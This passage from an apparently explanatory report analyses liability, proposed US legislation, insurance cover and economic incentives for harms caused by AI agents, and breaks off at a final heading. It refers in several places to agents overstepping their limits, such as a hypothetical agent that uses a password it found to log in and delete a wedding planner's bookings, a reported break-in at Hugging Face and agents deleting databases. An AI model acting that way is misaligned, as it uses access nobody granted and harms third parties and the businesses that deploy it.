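UETA's drafters had simple programs in mind, such as those that reorder stock when it runs low. Their commentary treats the electronic agent as a tool, much as the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's Assistant 27 years later. But they also foresaw that AI might let programs "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to adapt the definition. The difference between automatic and autonomous programs matters because, as Reed and colleagues explain, the user of an AI agent sets the goal while the agent chooses how to reach it. The owner of a stock program has effectively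 approved its rule for reordering, but a shopper who asks an AI agent for a television has not approved an order for six.

UETA gives individuals one protection that no contract can remove. Under section 10, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's electronic agent can cancel the transaction if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must promptly report the mistake, return anything received and not have benefited from it. Someone who typed "66" for "6" into a shop's ordering bot could use this rule if the bot never asked for confirmation. The rule is a poor fit for the six televisions, because the shopper's agent made the mistake rather than the shopper, and the shop may well have shown that agent a confirmation page.

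The shopper would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which gives more protection when the seller knew or should have known that something was wrong. A model law from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, applies a similar test to automated contracts, though it has no force until a country enacts it. Reed and colleagues summarise the test as making the user responsible unless the other side knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. A shop could probably enforce an order for six televisions under that test, because a small hotel might want that many, but it would have trouble enforcing an order for 600 sent to a one-bedroom flat.

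## American proposals to move liability towards developers or away from them

Neither the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act nor California's AB 316 makes a developer pay for what its agent does. Of five American proposals, none of which is law, four would do so in different circumstances and one would shield developers from some claims.

| | AI LEAD Act | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act | Future of Life Institute model bill | RISE Act |
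|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Developers | Developers and operators | Developers | Developers of the largest models | Professionals who use AI, in place of developers that disclose |
| For what harm | Physical, financial, reputational or emotional harm, or damage to property | Damage or loss from hacking | Harm caused by AI agents | Catastrophes, such as 100 deaths | AI errors in professional services |
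| Showing of fault | Carelessness, a broken promise or a dangerous defect | Developer: inadequate safeguards. Operator: knowledge of the danger | None | None | Recklessness or wilful misconduct removes the shield |
| Who can sue | Individuals, classes of individuals, federal and state attorneys general | Federal and state attorneys general, and probably victims | Third parties | Victims, including as a class, and the attorney general | No new right to sue |
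| What happens to the deployer | Liable for substantial changes or intentional misuse; can otherwise leave the case if the developer can pay | Liable if it meets the operator test | Press summaries mention only developers | Exempt | Professionals keep their existing duties |
| Where it stands | Introduced in September 2025 | Announced in October 2026 | Discussion draft of October 2026 | Published in July 2026 for legislators to adopt | Introduced in June 2025 |

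### Treating AI as a product

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (*S. 2937*, 2025) would let people sue AI developers much as they sue the makers of faulty machines. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, sponsored the bill, which went to the Judiciary Committee. A claimant could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. A developer would be liable for such a defect even if it had taken "all possible care" and had no contract with the claimant.

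The bill's definition of "design" includes training, testing and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product. A developer therefore could not defend itself by arguing that nobody had designed its model to search for passwords. But a claimant alleging careless design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. "Developer" covers anyone who designs, codes, produces or owns an AI system, so it would include an agent vendor such as Anysphere.

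A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system or caused harm by intentionally misusing it. Otherwise, the court would have to release the deployer on request, provided that the developer was also a defendant and could pay. If the developer was bankrupt or out of the court's reach, the deployer could have to pay in its place. For example, a shop that bought its agent from a start-up that then went bankrupt could have to pay for the start-up's mistakes, and its only recourse would be a claim against the bankrupt company.

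The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waived rights or "unreasonably" limited liability for harm the bill covers. It does not define "unreasonably", so courts would have to decide what the word means. A deployer that lost $400,000 and could recover only $24,000 would argue that the cap was unreasonable, and the vendor would argue that all its competitors used the same one.

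The bill might not help some businesses much. Its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but section 301 gives the right to sue only to individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general, and the bill elsewhere distinguishes individuals from corporations. A company like PocketOS would therefore probably have to sue under state law, although the ban on unreasonable limits could still help it there.

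The new rules would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. This would help past victims but could not improve safety retroactively, because a developer cannot go back and retrain a model it has already released.

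### Agents that hack

The AI LEAD Act mostly bases liability on a product's condition when the developer sold or distributed it. This would fit the Hugging Face break-in poorly, because the main model was an unreleased prototype. Hawley discussed such incidents at a Senate hearing he chaired on 30 September 2026. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes him as arguing that if a recklessly made agent crashes a hospital's emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible".

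Most of the other Republicans on the panel were closer to President Trump's position. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to compete with China, while Democrats pressed for mandatory safety standards.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that the common law, which judges develop case by case, was "flexible and adaptable enough" to deal with new situations. But he warned that having to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when an agent commits a cyberattack. He also recommended holding developers and deployers strictly liable when such an incident kills or seriously injures someone.

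The next day, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the same anti-hacking law. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator, which here seems to mean any business or person that uses an agent, would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.

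The developer test would largely close the intent gap because it depends on what the company knew about the agent's abilities, not on whether anyone ordered an attack. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so a dispute over the July break-in would mainly concern its safeguards.

"Should have known" describes ordinary carelessness, for which American criminal law seldom imprisons people. Roll Call describes the planned test for developers as "reckless design", which would normally mean that the company had consciously ignored a serious risk. Murphy has raised the prospect of prison for executives, so the difference would matter a great deal to an executive who had simply missed a warning.

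Reports differ on the bill's status. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the senators had introduced it, but Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, used the word "announced".

Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, would go further. On 7 October she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to her press release. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. A developer would be responsible for harm even if it had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Victims would then not need to show which step in training or testing had gone wrong, which is often the hardest thing for an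 outsider to prove.

### Catastrophes and professional users

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a template bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. It would make developers strictly liable when a frontier model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or causes at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm could come from one event or build up over any 12 months. The bill covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

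The institute compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, which already carry strict liability because they remain dangerous even when people take care. It also argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when only the developer has access to the evidence. The second argument is stronger because it does not depend on the comparison with explosives.

Because of the thresholds, victims of a flaw that caused $900 million in property damage and no other catastrophe would get nothing under the bill. A model trained more efficiently could stay below the computing threshold and be just as dangerous as one above it. The bill exempts deployers completely, though it leaves negligence and other existing claims in place. It would also void contracts that require other companies to indemnify a frontier developer.

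Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which would protect a developer from civil claims over AI errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish documents explaining how the model was trained and tested and how it should behave, and tell professionals about its known limitations. According to NBC News, this protection would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or self-driving vehicles.

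Lummis's office argues that current rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk even when trained professionals are using these tools". If a developer warns that its model is unreliable on children's doses and a doctor relies on it for a child anyway, it is reasonable to hold the doctor responsible. The doctor knows the patient, has the training to check the dose and usually has insurance.

The case for the shield is weaker when the model has a flaw that the developer disclosed only vaguely or did not know about. A doctor who checked the documents and used the model sensibly might not be negligent, and the patient could have nobody to sue. The shield also depends on a professional exercising judgement, so it is harder to justify if an agent sends the prescription before the doctor has read it.

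### One exposed password under three rules

Suppose a hotel buys an agent directly from a model developer and tells it to tidy the calendar on the hotel's website and touch nothing else. A manager has left a wedding planner's password in a file that the agent can read. The agent finds two events on the same date, logs in to the planner's own system and deletes her bookings. The planner is self-employed and loses $80,000. In testing, the developer had seen the model use passwords it found by chance, but neither fixed the problem nor warned customers.

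Under the AI LEAD Act, the planner could sue the developer because she is an individual and the bill covers financial injury. She could argue that a reasonable developer would have trained the model to stop, or added a check that kept it from using passwords nobody had supplied for the task. The developer would blame the exposed password. She could reply that careless password storage is foreseeable, and the developer's own tests would be evidence for this. The hotel had not modified the agent or intentionally misused it, so it could be dismissed from the case as long as the developer could pay.

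Under Hawley and Murphy's bill, she would have to show that the developer should have known its agent could break into other systems, and that it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The test results would again be her best evidence. The hotel would probably not be liable, because its manager was careless with a password but did not know what the agent would do with it.

Trahan's draft would make the planner's claim simplest, because the planner would have to prove that the developer's agent caused her loss but not that the developer was careless.

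The results differ more if the developer had tested the model thoroughly, found no such behaviour and added sensible safeguards:

| Rule | Who pays if the developer ignored its tests | Who pays if the developer took reasonable care |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developer | Developer, if the planner proves a dangerous defect; otherwise nobody |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developer | Nobody |
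| CLAIM Act | Developer | Developer |

"Nobody" here means that the planner bears the $80,000 loss herself unless she can win under another law. She could sue the hotel for negligence, and a developer that had paid her might try to recover a share from the hotel under state law. But none of the three rules would itself make the hotel pay, even though moving the password out of the agent's reach would have prevented the loss.

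### The White House and the FTC

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. According to Stanciuc, Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

The best argument for this position is that regulators would have to specify precautions in advance for a technology that changes every few months. A court can instead ask what would have prevented an actual injury, and each company can choose the cheapest way to avoid the next one. Ohm's remarks about the common law partly support this view.

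However, existing law does not make creators liable in the way Bessent describes. Contracts limit what customers can recover, people outside those contracts often have to prove negligence, and the main hacking law requires intent. According to Stanciuc, law professor Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, yet nobody would be liable. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026), a later article, calls for changes to the law. Taken literally, Bessent's principle is closer to Trahan's draft than to the existing law he wants to keep.

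The administration has also relied on public pressure. On 29 September, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Neither the commitments nor the warning would give the wedding planner a right to her $80,000.

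Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), resists the idea that agents are independent actors. If he is right that supposedly runaway systems were only following instructions, the law can treat an agent's conduct as that of the people who directed it. The Future of Life Institute wants much more regulation by lawsuit than the White House does, but its model bill would similarly bar developers from arguing in their defence that the model "acted on its own".

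Ferguson's view is a good answer to a company that blames its software, but it is less useful for deciding which of two companies is responsible. The hotel's records would show that the agent had broken its instructions, and the developer's would show that the developer had never told the agent to touch the planner's bookings. The FTC could act against unfair or deceptive practices, as Ohm suggested, but private victims cannot sue under the FTC Act.

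### Deterring useful models and excusing careless deployers

Opponents of the AI LEAD Act fear that it would hold back useful products. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), written by lawyers who defend manufacturers, objected that the bill's findings treat harm from chatbots as established, although no court had yet found a developer liable.

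The critics' best evidence is the bill's breadth. It has no minimum size for developers, and its definition of AI includes software that uses "static" computational methods to support decisions, which could cover a fairly ordinary scheduling program. Unlike the EU's directive, it does not exempt free software developed outside a business. A volunteer who published a small model could face the same kinds of claim as OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's proposal avoids this problem by covering only the largest models, but it leaves out smaller models that cause serious harm.

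The sponsors answer, in a one-page summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, that the bill prescribes no particular steps and leaves companies free to innovate. That is reasonable, but freedom to choose precautions is less useful to a small developer that cannot afford to defend even a weak claim. The bill's supporters include the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers and so has an interest in more lawsuits.

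Another objection is that developer liability is too lenient on careless deployers. The AI LEAD Act, for example, would let the hotel leave the case without paying anything for the exposed password. Supporters of developer liability could reply that victims need one solvent company to sue, and that most deployers cannot inspect or repair a model. Those reasons justify making the developer pay the planner first, but they do not explain why the developer should also bear the hotel's share.

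Other proposals would make both parties liable. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the draft Trump America AI Act, which would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. The hotel could be liable under that duty if a court decided that it should have expected the agent to use a password that had been left accessible. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would classify frontier models as products and authorise joint and several liability across the chain of companies involved.

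State legislatures are similarly divided. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some states have proposed joint liability for developers and deployers, while others offer safe harbours, or legal protection, to companies that follow recognised risk-management practices. A safe harbour could encourage the hotel to keep passwords away from its agent if the required practices included that precaution. If they required only a written policy, the hotel could qualify for protection and still leave the password in the file.

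## What insurers cover and exclude

When contracts leave a loss with the deployer, the deployer's insurance policy determines who pays for it. The purchasing agent cost its deployer $400,000, of which the vendor owed at most $24,000. If a policy covered the loss above a $25,000 deductible, the insurer would pay $375,000. The insurer could then usually take over the deployer's claim against the vendor, but it could recover at most $24,000. If the policy excluded AI, the deployer would bear at least $376,000.

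### Four policies and the gaps between them

A business may hold several policies that an agent's mistake could touch, and each covers a different kind of loss:

| Policy | What it mainly covers | Agent failure it might cover | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Other people's injuries and property damage, and claims such as defamation | A heating agent overheats a boiler and injures a tenant | Lost data and purely financial losses |
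| Technology errors and omissions (E&O) | Customers' claims over faulty technology products or services | A car rental firm sues PocketOS over its lost bookings | The policyholder's own losses |
| Cyber | The cost of break-ins, data breaches and some fraud | An intruder hijacks an agent and steals customer records | Mistakes by the company's own agent, in many policies |
| Directors and officers (D&O) | Claims against a company's leaders over how they ran it | Shareholders sue over exaggerated claims about an agent | The cost of repairing what the agent did |

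Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, explains that cover usually depends on the legal nature of the claim, not the technology. A claim that a hiring agent rejected applicants unfairly probably belongs under an employment disputes policy, while a claim that the same agent leaked their records belongs under a cyber policy. Insurers are narrowing each policy separately, so some losses may fall outside all of them.

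PocketOS's own loss may not fit a cyber policy. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion column, points out that cyber policies assume an intruder, and PocketOS had none. PocketOS could argue that the agent's access was unauthorised because nobody had given it the key for that task. The insurer would answer that PocketOS ran the agent itself and that the key was genuine. Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures, which would avoid the dispute over access.

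Hugging Face would have a better claim, because the software that entered its systems came from outside. But Cyber Daily's *Cyber insurers change policies to cover rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing whether a rogue agent fits their policies' description of a cyber criminal. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurance firm Armilla, expects cyber policies to cover some of these losses. He thinks cases with "no conventional attacker and potentially no unauthorised credential use" are harder.

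### The January 2026 exclusions

Many American insurers build their policies from standard forms drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three exclusions for generative AI. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide from a trade association for insurance agents, describes what each removes:

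| Form | Policy it amends | Cover it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Insurers choose whether to use these forms. If the landlord's insurer had added CG 40 47, the landlord might not be covered for a claim by the tenant injured by the boiler. CG 40 48 alone would not affect that claim. CG 35 08 would matter more to the company that made the heating agent.

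All three forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI. American courts often read that phrase as requiring only some causal connection, so the AI need not be the main cause. Suppose the landlord's caretaker used a chatbot to translate the boiler's manual, and a mistake in the translation led to the injury. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI. The landlord would answer that courts read exclusions narrowly and that a person set the boiler.

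*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It counts only three of the threats as directly excluded by the ISO forms, but warns that a broad reading of "arising out of" could exclude many more.

The ISO forms would have made little difference to PocketOS, because general liability policies seldom cover lost data. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion, for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. Leung and colleagues found that one Berkley form, written for D&O, E&O and similar policies, excluded 39 of the 55 threats. A software company with that form on its E&O policy could lose cover for the claims its customers are most likely to bring.

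It is unclear how many businesses have lost cover. In *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, LaPorte (2026) writes that insurers have won approval for AI exclusions in all 50 states, but approval does not show how often insurers use them. A founder of Testudo, an AI insurance firm that sells cover to replace what the ISO exclusions remove, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt those exclusions immediately.

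### Why cyber insurers are adding cover

Many cyber insurers have instead added wording that expressly covers AI incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure under the new wording, and fraud cover applies when someone uses a deepfake to trick an employee into sending money.

Cyber insurers can fairly easily confirm that they cover break-ins involving AI because, as Fenwick explains, many of them treat AI as an extension of risks they already cover. Stealing a password with AI, for example, is still theft. But this confirmation doesn't help a company whose own agent deletes the wrong database.

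A policy can also pay much less for an AI claim than its overall limit suggests. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays at most $500,000 for an AI claim. Leung and colleagues found that the cyber insurer Coalition appeared to cover 41 of the 55 threats, but they relied on public descriptions, including marketing, and call their counts an upper bound.

Specialist AI policies offer limits of up to $50 million, but they too can leave gaps for deployers. The Testudo policy that Big "I" describes covers claims by other people, such as a customer who loses money because of an AI's mistake, so it would not pay to rebuild the deployer's own records. The insurance broker Aon says insurers can still provide only a limited amount of this cover, according to TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises* (2026).

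### The claim that 90% of cover is "silent"

Cover is "silent" when a policy neither expressly includes nor excludes a risk, so the insurer may have to pay for a loss it never considered when it set the premium. Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks, especially after NotPetya in 2017 led to claims under policies not written for such attacks. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, then required its members to include or exclude cyber risks expressly.

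In July 2026 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) published *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026), which argues that insurers were repeating this mistake. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI co-wrote it with staff of insurers, brokers and universities. It says that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover, "unpriced, invisible, and potentially destabilizing".

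Trout and colleagues took the figure from a fact sheet by Aon, which employs three of them, and do not explain how Aon calculated it. News reports presented it as the study's own finding. Trout and colleagues also quote a remark that insurers probably "don't know how exposed they are to AI risks", which makes any exact percentage hard to trust. The broader claim that much of the cover is silent is more plausible, because most policies predate agents.

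AIUC has an interest in the result because it sells insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani replied that businesses cannot adopt AI "unless they know the risk has been quantified and managed".

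Some of the study's evidence supports the critics. AIUC estimates that each year from 2023 to 2025, public signs of AI incidents, such as lawsuits and banned accounts, roughly doubled while use more than quadrupled. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and mostly concern consumers. They also argue that the worst incidents are becoming more expensive, which matters more to an insurer than the number of small ones.

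Vendor contracts will not always settle which insurer pays. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes reports that, according to the study, a business customer is likely to blame the agent's developer, while the developer will say the customer configured the agent badly or gave it too much access. A contract that makes the customer responsible for an agent's actions would strengthen the developer's case, but it would not require the customer's insurer to cover the loss.

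### What applicants have to show

An underwriter decides whether to insure an applicant and at what price. Trout and colleagues recommend asking whether an agent only suggests actions or carries them out, whether it deals with customers, and how closely people oversee it. Underwriters should also ask about access controls, logs, the ability to undo changes, and whether the staff responsible understand the safeguards.

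Nearly all of these questions concern the deployer's controls. The choice of model matters mainly because it affects the results of tests on the whole system, which measure how often it fails in normal use and how badly it fails under attack. Trout and colleagues argue that two systems built on the same model can fail in very different ways. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, requires quarterly tests but includes no controls for model providers, so a certificate gives little information about how a developer trained its model.

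Underwriters also depend on honest answers from businesses. KYND, which sells risk data to insurers, warns that businesses do not always disclose their AI tools (Mixides, 2026, *KYND warns insurers of growing hidden AI accumulation risk*). An insurer that doesn't know about an agent can't ask what permissions the agent has.

There is little public evidence that certification lowers premiums for AI agents. AIUC requires certification through an audit against AIUC-1 as a condition of buying its policy, not as a way to earn a discount. Trout and colleagues support the idea of discounts with examples from cyber insurers, which offer up to 25% off for excellent security, and nuclear insurers, which have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports.

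They propose a formula for pricing AI cover:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × shared-risk loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a year, and one action in a million causes a failure that costs $400,000. The expected annual loss is $4,000. If the system and sector factors are both 1, the shared-risk loading is 1.25 and the profit margin is 20%, the premium is $6,250. If certified controls reduce the system factor to 0.8, the premium falls to $5,000. The deployer saves $1,250 a year, which might not pay for the audit required for certification.

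Insurers need good evidence about which controls work before they can offer such a discount. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu (2026) tested controls based on records of what agents did, using 1,000 records from programming tasks. The controls reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. This is encouraging evidence that controls can limit losses, but insurers cannot use programming records to work out how much a refund agent would cost them. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article by the actuary Li, describes a more basic difficulty. Agents behave unpredictably and often leave thin records, so an insurer may struggle to establish what happened even after a loss.

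### One flaw and 10,000 claims

Like vendors, insurers fear a single flaw that harms every customer at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance of losing $400,000 in a year. It should expect about 100 claims, totaling $40 million. If the failures are independent, the number of claims will almost always be between 70 and 130. Premiums of $5,000 each would bring in $50 million, enough to cover the claims in most years.

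If all 10,000 agents use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update makes them all fail, the average loss is still $40 million a year. But in most years the insurer pays nothing, and in a bad year it owes $4 billion. Insuring more customers of that model would only increase the loss in a bad year.

Real agents fall between these extremes because their permissions and safeguards differ. But Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply over 80% of the market for models that businesses build on. Many companies keep a second developer's model as a backup, which helps during an outage but cannot restore records the first model has already deleted.

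Kevin Kalinich of Aon, who co-wrote the study, told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's mistake. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers such linked losses across insurers' customers.

Insurers currently limit their exposure to this risk with low payout caps and exclusions. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model until insurers can manage them. Under such an exclusion, a deployer harmed by a flaw in the model could recover only through its capped claim against the vendor, even if the deployer's own controls were good.

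The exclusion would also be hard to apply. An insurer would have to show that the model caused the loss, rather than the vendor's software or the deployer's settings. To test this, Trout and colleagues suggest running the same input through the model without the surrounding software, which would require detailed logs.

They suggest that model developers could insure the largest losses through a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers, as nuclear plant operators have done. They doubt that private insurers could cover much of a catastrophe costing more than $50 billion, and expect governments to provide most of that cover.

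## How the party that pays affects spending on alignment and containment

A company has more reason to prevent an agent's mistakes when it expects to pay for them. Contracts, court rulings and insurance influence who bears a loss, so they also affect how much a model developer spends on alignment and how much a deployer spends on containment.

Economists have a standard model of accidents that two parties can each help to prevent. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets it out as a search for the lowest possible value of this sum:

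x + y + p(x, y)L

For an AI agent, x is the developer's spending on alignment, y is the deployer's spending on containment, p(x, y) is the chance of harm given that spending, and L is the size of the loss. The aim is to minimize the total cost, x + y + p(x, y)L, which seldom means preventing every accident. As in Judge Hand's formula, a precaution is worthwhile only if it costs less than the losses it is expected to prevent.

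However, each company minimises only its own costs. A deployer that bears the whole loss will weigh y against p(x, y)L, but it doesn't control x. A developer that bears none of the loss gains nothing by raising x.

Many businesses use the same AI model. If N deployers use it, the sum becomes:

x + Ny + Np(x, y)L

Every deployer has to pay for its own containment, but the developer pays for alignment once, however many deployers benefit.

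### One hundred deployers

To illustrate the incentives with invented figures, suppose 100 deployers use agents built on one developer's model, and each has a 10% chance per year of losing $1 million. The developer could spend $1 million on alignment to halve that chance for all of them. Each deployer could spend $20,000 on containment to cut its own chance by 60%.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Each deployer's chance of loss | Expected losses | Total cost |
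|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 10% | $10m | $10m |
| Alignment only | $1m | 5% | $5m | $6m |
| Containment only | $2m | 4% | $4m | $6m |
| Both | $3m | 2% | $2m | $5m |

If deployers bear their own losses, each will spend $20,000 on containment, because that reduces its expected loss from $100,000 to $40,000. The developer loses nothing when an agent fails, so it doesn't spend the $1 million on alignment. The total cost is $6 million.

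If the developer has to refund every loss, it will pay for alignment, which saves it $5 million. The deployers then have no reason to spend $20,000 each to prevent losses that the developer will refund. The total is again $6 million.

Both rules waste $1 million a year because one worthwhile precaution is not taken. The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) makes the general point that a party that bears none of a loss will spend too little on preventing it.

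Alignment is especially easy to neglect when deployers bear the losses. Once a deployer has contained its agent, alignment would reduce the deployer's chance of loss from 4% to 2%, which is worth $20,000 a year. Alignment costs $1 million, so no deployer would pay for it alone. Together the 100 deployers would gain $2 million, twice that cost, but each would prefer to let the others pay. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds the same "collective-action problem" in a more detailed model of one developer that sells to several competing businesses.

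The waste grows with the number of deployers. With 10,000 deployers, the total cost would be $600 million a year with containment alone and $401 million with both precautions. Alignment would still cost only $1 million, so a rule that gave the developer no reason to pay for it would waste $199 million a year.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic study of accident law, proposed a simpler test, under which the party that could have avoided the accident most cheaply (the "cheapest cost avoider") pays for it. The test works well for the £400 lamp refund, which a few lines of code would have stopped.

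Shavell points out that the cheapest-avoider test assumes either party could prevent the accident alone, in which case only the cheaper precaution is worth taking. In the example with 100 deployers, neither party can prevent every loss. Alignment costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of losses, while containment costs $2 million and prevents $6 million. Each saves $4 million after its cost, so the test produces a tie. Choosing either party as the cheapest avoider would leave the other with no reason to act.

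Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, asked instead which party was better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. That version is more useful for agents if courts apply it to one kind of failure at a time. A deployer knows whether its agent can reach the only copy of the company's records, and can make another copy. A developer that has seen its model use passwords it came across in testing knows about a danger that no customer could have measured.

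### Bargaining around the rule

The law may not need to choose the right party to pay, because companies can make their own arrangements. This argument comes from Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). In *AI at Your Side*, Galiani works through its best-known example, a rancher whose cattle damage a farmer's crops. Each animal sells for $300 and does $100 of damage. The fourth costs $250 to raise, so it earns the rancher $50. If the rancher must pay for damage, he stops at three animals. If he doesn't have to, the farmer can offer him between $50 and $100 to give up the fourth. The herd ends at three either way, but the rule affects who ends up richer.

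Medema (2020) formally states the conclusion that rational parties who can bargain without cost will reach an efficient outcome, whoever starts with the legal right. Coase did not consider this his central point. Real bargaining has costs, and the legal rule matters most when they prevent a deal.

In the example with 100 deployers, some deals are much easier to make than others. Suppose the developer has aligned its model and must refund every loss. Containment would save the developer $30,000 per deployer, so it could offer a $25,000 discount to each deployer that limited its agent's permissions and kept backups. Each side would gain $5,000. The deal would be profitable for both sides even if no other deployer agreed, and the developer could check that the deployer had taken the promised precautions.

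If deployers bear the losses, no deployer can buy alignment for itself alone. The developer could solve this by aligning the model first and then raising each deployer's annual fee by $15,000, which is less than the $20,000 each would save. The developer would spend $1 million and collect an extra $1.5 million.

That plan depends on deployers believing that the model has become safer. Shavell considers customers who know how risky a type of product is on average but can't tell whether one maker's product is safer than another's. No maker can charge more for care that its customers can't see, so without liability none of them takes any. Most deployers probably can't tell how models differ in risk either. A deployer would need to run many comparable tasks to notice that its chance of a disaster had fallen from 4% to 2% a year.

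*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that developers cannot completely solve this by disclosing more, because they can't fully predict their own systems. A developer could support its claims with a warranty. A promise to refund half the losses of a deployer that uses containment would cost $10,000 a year per customer if the model was aligned and $20,000 if it was not, so a developer with a safer model could offer the warranty at a lower price. But Shavell warns that customers who underestimate a risk will not want to pay for a warranty against it.

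The developer's bargaining power also affects how much it spends on safety. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests in safety before it negotiates fees, and through those fees it captures only part of the benefit to its customers. If the developer in the example could capture 40% of the deployers' $2 million gain, it would receive $800,000, so it would not spend $1 million to produce that gain.

Tsoy also considers what happens if a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the businesses to the developer. Safety spending and profits stay the same, because the developer recovers the cost through higher fees. This is Coase's argument again, and it relies on each business negotiating both its fee and its own safety spending with the developer, whereas a customer that clicks to accept standard terms negotiates neither. The result is also an imperfect guide to containment, because the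 businesses in Tsoy's model spend their safety money on training the AI model further.

A company that deals with many deployers could bargain with the developer for all of them. An insurer that covered the 100 deployers in full, after they had contained their agents, would expect to pay $4 million a year. Alignment would save it $2 million, so it would have good reason to press the developer for a safer model or charge more for agents that used a worse one. The proposal that insurers exclude failures of the underlying model is sensible protection against thousands of simultaneous claims, but it would remove that reason. An agent vendor could also bargain for its customers if it bore their losses, but vendors' contracts usually leave most of those losses with the customer.

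### Dividing the loss

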